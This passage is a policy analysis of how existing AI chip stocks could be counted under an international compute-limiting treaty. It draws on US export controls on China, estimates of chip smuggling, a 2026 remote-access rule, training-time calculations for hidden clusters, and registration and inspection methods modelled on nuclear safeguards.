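There is a good case for controlling production first and leaving existing chips for later, mainly because the uncounted stock can then only shrink. *How to Catch a GPU* observes that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because nothing can replenish the hidden supply. The owner of a hidden cluster can't replace chips that fail or upgrade to better ones. Even Scher and colleagues, who insist on a search, describe the life of AI chips as "typically only a few years" and for that reason would restrict sales of chips less tightly than sales of the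 machines that make them.

Chips are also easiest to count when they are produced. Searching warehouses and private data centers is slower and more intrusive, and governments may refuse it. If they delay the factory count until they agree on the search, the uncounted stock will double every nine months. While production grows, older chips make up a shrinking share of total computing power, even if no one searches for them. A registry of new chips opened in 2023 would by now cover almost all of the world's AI computing power.

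This reasoning holds for some purposes. A control meant to slow growth works from its first day, and old chips barely matter. A registry meant to cover most of the world's AI computing does so quickly if production keeps growing. In the model, the uncounted share falls below a tenth in about two and a half years with continued growth and in about four and a half years under the cap. Dilution also offers some reassurance to a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival, because a fixed hidden stock matters less each year relative to a growing one.

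A cap on new production eventually limits the world's total compute, but only after five to ten years and at several times the starting stock, unless it cuts production far below the current rate. Governments that want a lower total sooner have to retire working chips.

The argument fails for a ban on training runs above a certain size, because three years after the start, 34 million of the original 40 million H100e are still running, regardless of what has happened to production. If computing needs fall threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, each surviving H100 could do as much after three years as 27 could at the start, and the old stock could do about 23 times as much as on the first day. Their proposed limits on AI research might slow that decline. Without such limits, the danger from uncounted chips would grow until nearly all of them had worn out. For the stock of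 September 2026, that would be 2031 at the earliest and more likely the mid-2030s.

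## What US chip controls on China show about existing stocks

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls limit the flow of new chips into China, though not how many chips factories make. China's stock of computing power has kept growing, partly because the restrictions did not remove chips that were already there.

### The sequence of rules

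The first rule required a license for chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, which stopped ordinary sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same arithmetic speed for AI work, so an H800 counts as one H100e. Chinese companies bought these chips for about a year. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, then ended those sales with its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

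Nvidia's next chip for China was the much weaker H20. The Commerce Department required a license for it in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports. Since December 2025 the United States has allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, but Chinese regulators have again held up most shipments, which is why so many H200s are sitting in Hong Kong.

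| US rule | Chips it stopped | What Chinese buyers already had |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100, H100 | About two years of A100 purchases |
| October 2023 | A800, H800 | Another year of purchases, mainly of the A800 and H800 |
| April 2025 | H20 | Almost $18 billion of H20s |

The Financial Times reported in August 2023, before the second rule, that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, equal to some 32,000 H100e, and another $4 billion of Nvidia GPUs for 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the combined computing power of China's H20s at 220,000 H100e, or about 1.5 million chips at 0.15 H100e each. All of these H20s could keep running after the April 2025 rule.

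### What Chinese companies said about their reserves

In November 2023, a month after the second rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough H800s to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the same month that Baidu's chip reserves would let it keep improving its chatbot for one or two years. Both executives had reason to reassure shareholders, but DeepSeek's experience supports their claims. It released its V3 model, trained on 2,048 H800s, in December 2024, fourteen months after the H800 ban.

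Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, argued in *The Rise of DeepSeek* (January 2025) that it was too early to tell whether the controls had failed, though some commentators took DeepSeek's success as proof that they had. The H800 was about as good as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes, so in Heim's view effective restrictions began only in October 2023. Controls on hardware also take time to have an effect. Chinese companies were still using data centers with tens of thousands of chips that predated the restrictions, while American companies were building centers for hundreds of thousands. Heim expected the test to come when the Chinese companies needed to upgrade or expand.

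Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the same month that DeepSeek's chips were probably a mix of chips shipped before they were banned, chips not yet banned and smuggled chips. Amodei wanted stricter controls and his company competes with DeepSeek, but the first two categories follow from the dates of the rules.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI has published two figures for China that seem inconsistent. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's customs-based data, released in October 2026, show that about 10 percent of the computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in China.

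The ownership figure counts chips that customers in mainland China bought legally, including Huawei's. The customs figure counts chips by the country where they ended up, regardless of who owns them. Neither includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

The customs data also extend into 2026, but that explains little of the difference. If sales kept to their trend, the world's stock grew by about 11 million H100e in the first half of 2026, to 31 million. To go from 5 percent of the stock to 10, China would have needed about 2 million of those, or 18 percent. But the United States acquired 78 percent of the new computing power in that period, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. If China had acquired 18 percent, only 4 percent would have been left for the rest of the world.

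Smuggled chips could account for most of the gap. Without them, China had about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, just over 5 percent of the stock. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through that year raises the total to almost 1.8 million, or 9 percent. The customs figure would include smuggled chips if they appear in China's import records, which is plausible. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that China records the country where a server was made, even if it arrived through another country.

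The estimate for September 2026 is about 4 million H100e in China using the customs share, which is the figure used earlier, but only about 2 million using the ownership share. If a treaty relied on China's own declaration, the parties would have to decide which estimate to check it against.

China has a larger share of the world's AI chips than of their total computing power. One estimate puts its share of chips at about 18 percent, which means the average chip in China has little more than half the computing power of the world average. The export limits are one reason, since Nvidia made the less powerful H20 only to comply with them. Inspectors would therefore have to register more chips per unit of computing power in China than elsewhere.

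Epoch AI reports that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power has fallen over time. Because the world's total tripled in 2025, their share could have fallen by up to two-thirds that year without any loss of computing power.

It is also unclear how much of the fall the controls caused. American cloud companies were spending heavily on data centers regardless of the controls, and the Chinese government turned away many H20s and H200s that the United States was willing to sell. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI computing power by the end of 2025, at least on paper, but its output is small by world standards. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

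### How many chips reached China despite the controls

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for its smuggling estimate is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have supplied more than half of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI used two methods, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on the market for those chips inside China.

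The diversion method starts with twelve cases from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two of them make up nine-tenths of the total. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million of it reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

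Epoch AI reduces the alleged amounts to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has been detected. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged total is real and a quarter of all smuggling has been detected, the true amount is 600,000 H100e. If the detection rate is 80 percent, it is about 190,000, and if the rate is 10 percent, it is 1.5 million. The full simulation produces similar numbers, with a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

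The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a detection rate that nobody has measured. Epoch AI's median of about 25 percent draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are around 25 and 33 percent, respectively. The upper end of its range is 80 percent in the report's main text but 60 percent in a note.

The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then raises the total because some buyers probably arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

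Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion method. The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either method alone. Averaging narrows an interval this way if the two methods' errors are independent. But both methods use several of the same cases, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

Two earlier estimates of chip smuggling were lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025.

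| Estimate (90% interval) | Years | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is almost 50 percent higher than Zakaria's measured in H100e but only 23 percent higher in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips sent in 2025 were Blackwells. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the 2024 figure and Epoch AI's resale method also borrows from Grunewald and Fist.

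Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling. At $37,200 each, $3 billion would buy about 80,000 B200s, or 200,000 H100e, though some of the money presumably paid for other server parts.

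Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a much higher figure, writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Including its share of the power for the server and cooling, an H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts and a B200 roughly 2, so 1.5 gigawatts could run between 1 million and 1.9 million H100e. Their total does not contradict Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, because it includes part of 2026, when they think public trade statistics alone point to at least $11 billion of shipments. But it relies on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, and the trade statistics also cover ordinary servers. They infer from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 that many of the servers contained AI chips.

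### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 GPUs

From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's data centers and listed servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI, which takes both GPU counts from press reports, estimates that the other 50,000 or so were mostly B200s, with a combined capacity of about 111,000 H100 equivalents.

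Nobody has proved that those GPUs went to China. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites outside the catalog, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled. If all of them were smuggled, it would be the second-largest smuggling case on record.

Megaspeed's GPUs should have been unusually easy to count, because a single company had bought them all within about two years and their manufacturer, Nvidia, took part in the check. Even so, 37 percent of the GPUs were unaccounted for. People noticed the shortfall only because they could compare the catalog with import records. Without those records, a count of 86,000 would have looked complete. Inspectors looking for older chips would often not know how many to expect, because the chips may have changed hands several times since their first sale.

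### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to import. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains how a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exemption.

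Since November 2023, the regulations have required a license to sell these chips to a foreign subsidiary if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. But in May 2025 the government stopped enforcing a broader rule on AI chips that had reorganized this requirement, and some sellers began to ask whether the requirement still applied. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that it did. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), officials spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had let Chinese-owned firms in Malaysia and Singapore buy Blackwell chips without a license.

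The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the controls on buying chips to cover using them as well. Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

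Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16). The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s or 300 B200s. It applies to a single data center or a linked group that shares work as a unit.

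That limit is about 47 times the 16 H100e at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. A Chinese developer renting 760 H100s, just under the limit, could repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the run took 2.8 million H800 hours.

Unlike the earlier controls, the rule can apply to chips that were sold long ago. Suppose an operator in Thailand bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 to serve local customers and now wants to rent all of them to a Chinese developer. The operator would need a license for this change of use, even though no chip would cross a border. This would be true even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had never dealt with the original exporter. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule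 exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed.

It also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

The effects were quick. Within about two weeks, Nanos and colleagues relayed reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Nvidia had reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. These accounts are early and mostly second-hand, but restricting the use of existing chips clearly takes less time than waiting for them to wear out.

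Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier data center deals "contestable", and suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds linked sites together. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures before the rule took effect. Nanos and colleagues point to a domestic gap, since Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

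A more basic weakness of the rule as a way to govern existing chips is that it creates no register of them. The license requirement depends on what data centers and exporters know about their customers, whom they must investigate themselves. The rule also does nothing about chips already inside China.

### What carries over to a worldwide cap

The Chinese case suggests that a control on new chips has two delays. The first lasts until developers need more chips than they have in reserve, which takes a year or two, going by what Baidu said in 2023. The second lasts until the old chips wear out, which has barely begun in China. With service lives of five to eight years, A100s bought in 2021 will wear out between 2026 and 2029, and H800s bought in 2023 between 2028 and 2031. Every substitute chip that the United States allowed and later banned extended this second delay. The last H20s to arrive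 before the April 2025 rule should run until at least 2030. The first delay matters more for a government trying to stay ahead of a rival, and the second for a treaty that bans large training runs.

Export controls change who gets AI chips without limiting how many are made worldwide. US policy on the H200 makes this explicit by requiring evidence, before a license is granted, that the sale will not reduce the capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. As stocks elsewhere grew, China's old chips therefore became a smaller share of the world total. A worldwide cap on production would mostly stop that decline.

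Smuggling would undermine a global cap on chips less than it undermines export controls, because moving a server from Malaysia to China doesn't change the world's total. Uncounted production would break a cap, but estimates of smuggling don't measure it, since the smuggled chips came from Nvidia's ordinary output. Smuggling would still be a problem for any treaty that also needs to know where chips are.

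Enforcement would be harder under a tight cap. The United States can press a foreign data center to obey the remote-access rule because the operator will want to buy more chips. If chip production stopped, the United States would have no new chips to withhold, and governments would need some other way to make owners declare the chips they already had.

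## What an undeclared share of the stock could train

The roughly 50,000 GPUs missing from Megaspeed's data centers had a combined capacity of about 111,000 H100e, or 0.3 percent of the world's stock. If they ran together in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest the draft treaty permits, in about two and a half hours. How much such a gap matters depends on the size of run an agreement forbids and whether the missing chips can work together.

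The time a training run takes is

training time = required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved)

Scher and colleagues give an example of 16 H100s, each running at half its rated 8-bit speed, or 990 trillion operations per second. Together the chips perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which gives the same 7.3 days and two years as in the draft treaty. The table applies these assumptions to larger clusters.

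| H100e | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic, and DeepSeek got much less computation from its chips. The chip-hours it reported for V3 work out to roughly 300 trillion operations per second from each H800, or 15 percent of the chip's rated 8-bit speed. At that rate, every training time in the table would be 3.3 times as long, and 16 chips would need more than six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

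### The 16-chip line

Scher and colleagues would let groups of up to 16 H100e go unmonitored, because a group that size can reach the lower limit in a week but would take impractically long to reach the upper one. Few individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce because smaller groups are harder to find, but Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to drop to 8.

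An owner might try to split a large cluster into many small ones. The treaty therefore treats chips as a single group if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. A few newer chips are enough to exceed the treaty's threshold for cluster size, because one server with eight B200s has about 20 H100e.

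The declaration threshold works less well for the treaty's third limit, which forbids more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them free to download. Sixteen H100s could add 10²³ FLOP of training to one of these in 73 days, or in about eight months at DeepSeek's rate, so somebody could break this limit within a year without owning enough chips to have to declare them.

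### A tenth of a percent, one percent, five percent

The largest training run with a public estimate as of mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably larger than Grok 4's. This table uses the same assumptions as the last one and a world stock of 40 million H100e.

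| Undeclared share | H100e | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 7 hours | 146 days |
| 1% | 400,000 | 42 minutes | 15 days |
| 5% | 2 million | 8 minutes | 3 days |

All three shares could reach 10²² FLOP within five minutes, less time than it takes to set up the job.

Achieving these times would also require every missing chip to be in one cluster, which is unlikely for the larger shares. The largest known data center in mid-2026 had about 700,000 H100e, so 2 million would fill nearly three of them. Even 400,000 would have exceeded the largest site in June 2025, which Epoch AI put at about 300,000.

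Suppose instead that the 40,000 H100e are in 1,000 separate groups of 40 that never exchange data. No group could repeat Grok 4's run in less than 400 years, so scattering the chips removes the danger under a loose limit on training compute. But each group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten months, or in less than three years at DeepSeek's rate, so scattering them only delays the danger under a strict limit.

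### Better methods on the same chips

Better algorithms and data reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability, so a hidden cluster can train better models each year without adding chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the yearly reduction, about 2.5-fold. The estimate pools four earlier measurements, with half the weight on one that tracks the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test. Tadepalli weights it this way to estimate how many automated researchers a given set of chips could support. The other three measurements concern training. Two of them give 2.5-fold and 2.7-fold a year, and the third, which counts only gains that don't depend on the size of the training run, gives 1.1-fold.

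Other estimates for training are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold, close to the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets about 9-fold when it tracks only the models with the best algorithms of their time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. That figure is meant to include all training after a model's first pass through its data, which published measurements mostly miss.

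A hidden developer might do better still, because matching a known result is easier than being first. It can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff wrote the draft treaty, measured this effect in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of benchmark score, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold on a weighted average, but estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

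One critic replied that such a wide spread made the method unreliable and that newer models are better tuned to the benchmarks, but agreed that threefold was too low. The analysis's final estimate for the coming year is 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

| Yearly gain | What 10²⁴ FLOP can do after three years, in today's FLOP | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP can do what 5 × 10²⁶ can today |
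|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | 2.7 |
| 20-fold | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 |

Even developers who obey a fixed FLOP limit can therefore train more capable models every year. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, governments that want to hold ability constant would have to lower the upper limit from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years, and the 16-chip line to less than one H100e. At some point ordinary home computers would exceed the chip limit. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well as chips.

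A cluster that can't grow may gain less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern language models with LSTMs, an older type of network. For models trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations it tested give a combined gain of roughly 8-fold. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the extrapolated gain from switching from LSTMs to an early transformer is 352-fold on its own. So some of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and an owner with a fixed number of chips would miss that part.

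However, the largest experiment behind this result used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the treaty's upper limit. The experiments also didn't test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. One way to get better data is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation. A hidden developer with a few hundred chips and a good downloaded model could distill a smaller model in a similar way.

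Steady progress also makes very long runs pointless. At the threefold rate, an owner of 16 H100s who would need two years to train a model starting today could reach the same ability sooner by waiting about nine months, because the run would then take only eleven months. An effective ban on research would remove this reason to wait.

### What scattered and older chips lack

In ordinary training, every group of chips has to combine its corrections to the model with those of the other groups after each step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, those corrections come to 140 gigabytes. If ten groups of 16 H100s in different towns shared the work, with 4 million tokens (pieces of words) in each step, the arithmetic for a step would take about 11 seconds. Sending 140 gigabytes over a 25-gigabit link would take 45 seconds, so the chips would be idle at least three-quarters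 of the time. Methods that exchange corrections less often would shorten the wait, but the draft treaty restricts research into them. Slow links are less of an obstacle to running a finished model, which requires much less communication.

Power and repairs become a problem only for large clusters. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100 H100s draw 150 kilowatts and 100,000 draw 150 megawatts. At the rate of GPU and memory faults that Meta recorded while training Llama 3, the small cluster would have about nine faults a year and the large one about 25 a day. The large cluster's operators would need engineers at all hours and spare parts that no manufacturer could openly sell them. They would also need researchers, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this kind of work.

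Older chips are also worse at running AI agents on long tasks, because the chip's fast memory has to hold a record of the whole session so far. SemiAnalysis reports that long conversations strain this memory, and operators have to move part of the record to slower memory. Recent chips handle this better, which helps explain why the world's capacity to run agents has grown faster than its 8-bit computing power. Epoch AI reports that agent capacity grows 4.6-fold a year and 8-bit computing power 2.6-fold. At those rates, a hidden stock that began with 5 percent of each would have 1.1 percent of the agent capacity and 1.9 percent of the computing power a year later.

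The same weakness slows reinforcement learning, in which a model trains by attempting many tasks and learning from the results. Generating those attempts is the same work as running a finished model. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's best ones, and those models should fit older chips more easily.

### Which gaps matter under which limit

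The formula also gives the number of chips needed to finish a run by a deadline, which is 90 days in this table. The lower figure in each range assumes half the rated speed, and the higher one assumes DeepSeek's rate.

| Size of run | H100e needed | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 to 430 | 0.0003% to 0.001% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 to 4,300 | 0.003% to 0.01% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 to 43,000 | 0.03% to 0.1% |
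| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 65,000 to 220,000 | 0.2% to 0.5% |

No realistic count of the existing stock would be complete enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A registry that covered 99.99 percent of the stock would still miss 4,000 H100e, enough for about 30 clusters of 130. Slow connections between sites would offer little protection, since 130 H100e fit in a single room. The smallest gap that matters is a few hundred chips, regardless of who owns them.

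A training limit near Grok 4's size tolerates many more undeclared chips than a lower limit would. Undeclared chips matter only if tens of thousands are in one place with fast links, ample power and skilled staff. A single hidden data center with 0.5 percent of the stock could train a model above the limit within three months, but even 1 percent is harmless under this limit if it is spread over thousands of small owners. Inspectors would therefore learn more from the size of the largest undeclared cluster than from the total number of undeclared chips.

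That tolerance shrinks as training methods improve. If they improve 2.5-fold a year, matching Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take only 4,000 to 14,000 H100e after three years, when most of the chips sold by September 2026 would still be running. If they improve 10-fold a year, it would take 65 to 220 H100e.

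## Ways to bring existing chips into the count

Governments could probably register most of the world's AI computing power within weeks, because five companies own about 71 percent of it and know where their chips are. The remaining chips are harder to find when they are held in smaller groups, and a few hundred H100 equivalents are enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under an agreement, governments would therefore start with registration, which is quick and cheap, and then search for unregistered chips.

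### Sales and shipping records

Almost every accelerator now in use was invoiced when it was sold. In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues set out a detailed plan for finding existing chips. Governments would collect the past few years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and their distributors. Matching the records would give a list of buyers and the number of chips of each model that should exist. A few years of records would cover nearly all of the stock's computing power, since chips sold before September 2023 account for only 2 to 4 percent of it.

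This step could be done in weeks because the records already exist. Server makers' records matter as much as Nvidia's, because Nvidia's often end with the sale to the server maker. Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government project bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for Nvidia chips but less certain for Chinese ones. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and foreign inspectors could determine the true figure only if Huawei gave them its real records.

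Sales records also don't show where chips go after smugglers or later owners pass them on. To trace these chips, Scher and colleagues propose that police watch resellers and repair shops, and sometimes pose as buyers or sellers.

### Owners' declarations

The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to register every group of chips above a 16-chip threshold. The register must list the chips' serial numbers and locations and describe how they are linked. After registering the chips, a country must give 14 days' notice before moving any of them.

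An owner can leave chips out of a declaration, but Baker argues that even false declarations are useful because the liar has to supply details that inspectors can check. If Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, another country would have to know about many bases to prove the figure false. A visit to one base could be enough if Russia reported the number at each. A register that lists chips by serial number and building has the same advantage over a national total.

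Inspectors don't need to check every chip on the register. Baker gives a formula for the size of a random sample:

chips to check = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

Here *N* is the number of registered chips, *M* is the number missing from their listed places, and *p* is the chance of noticing that at least one is gone. At a site with 50,000 registered chips, of which 500 are missing, about 230 checks give a 90 percent chance of noticing. If 10,000 of the 30 million chips on a worldwide register were missing, inspectors would need about 6,900 checks for the same chance. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, checked about 25,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material in 2019. But this method detects only the removal of chips that an owner had registered.

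The treaty's commentary also suggests the option of declaring sites in stages, largest first. Countries would declare those above 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and so on. The appendix has a faster timetable, shown here with Scher and colleagues' views on how hard sites of each size are to find.

| H100e in one group | Difficulty of finding it | Registered by | Satellite images |
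|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | May be quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | Not useful |
| 16 | Challenging | Year 2 | Not useful |

Starting with the largest groups of chips counts most of the computing power quickly, because a few large sites hold most of the chips. It also covers the groups that could break a training limit soonest. But the two years allowed for groups of 16 to 100 H100e conflict with the treaty's own 120-day deadline. At half its rated speed, a group just under 100 H100e needs about four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could complete six such runs before its registration was due. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach may also give governments more opportunity to hide chips.

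### The opening inventory

After the first declaration, the register changes only as inspectors add new chips and remove retired ones. If a country declares 3.9 million H100e when it has 4 million, the total will be 100,000 short until the undeclared chips wear out, even if inspectors record every later change perfectly.

Nuclear accounting has the same weakness. Baker describes how the IAEA seals containers of nuclear material or monitors them with cameras. If nobody has opened a container since the last visit, inspectors can assume their earlier count still holds. This saves a lot of work, but it also carries forward any error in that count.

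Early IAEA inspections found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it claimed in its first declaration. Nuclear inspectors can take samples for laboratory analysis, and enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that they can detect from some distance. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, and swabbing the walls of a room would not show that it once held a rack of H100s.

Proving that a declaration is complete takes much longer than checking the items it lists. By the end of 2021, 132 states had accepted the IAEA's stronger inspections, which allow visits to undeclared sites. The agency was still evaluating 60 of them for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

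### A balance of sales, declarations and retirements

Sales records provide a check on the opening inventory that doesn't depend on the owners:

unexplained chips = chips sold − chips declared − verified retirements

Suppose the records for the whole world came out like this.

| Entry | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips sold | 40 million |
| Chips that owners declare | 38 million |
| Retirements with proof | 0.5 million |
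| Unexplained | 1.5 million |

If the sales figure is an outside estimate that could be off by 10 percent, true sales were between 36 million and 44 million. The unexplained amount could then be as high as 5.5 million. It could be below zero, which would mean that owners had declared more chips than were sold. A balance this rough can't reliably detect a hidden stock smaller than about 4 million H100e.

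The next table shows how much a more accurate sales figure would help, assuming the hidden chips run together for 90 days at half their rated speed.

| Error in the sales figure | Hidden stock it could mask | What that stock could train |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 million H100e | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 1% | 400,000 H100e | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 0.1% | 40,000 H100e | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 0.001% | 400 H100e | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

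The makers' own records should be far more accurate than any estimate from revenue. When Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had, it removed an error of about 740,000 H100e. But even perfect sales records would not show how many chips owners have already scrapped without witnesses. The stock is about a year old on average, so if 1 percent of chips fail each year, owners have scrapped roughly 400,000 H100e. At the Titan supercomputer's rate of 4 percent, they have scrapped about 1.6 million. The 1.5 million unexplained H100e in the example could therefore all be scrap, or they could fill two hidden data centers, each as large as the biggest one known in mid-2026.

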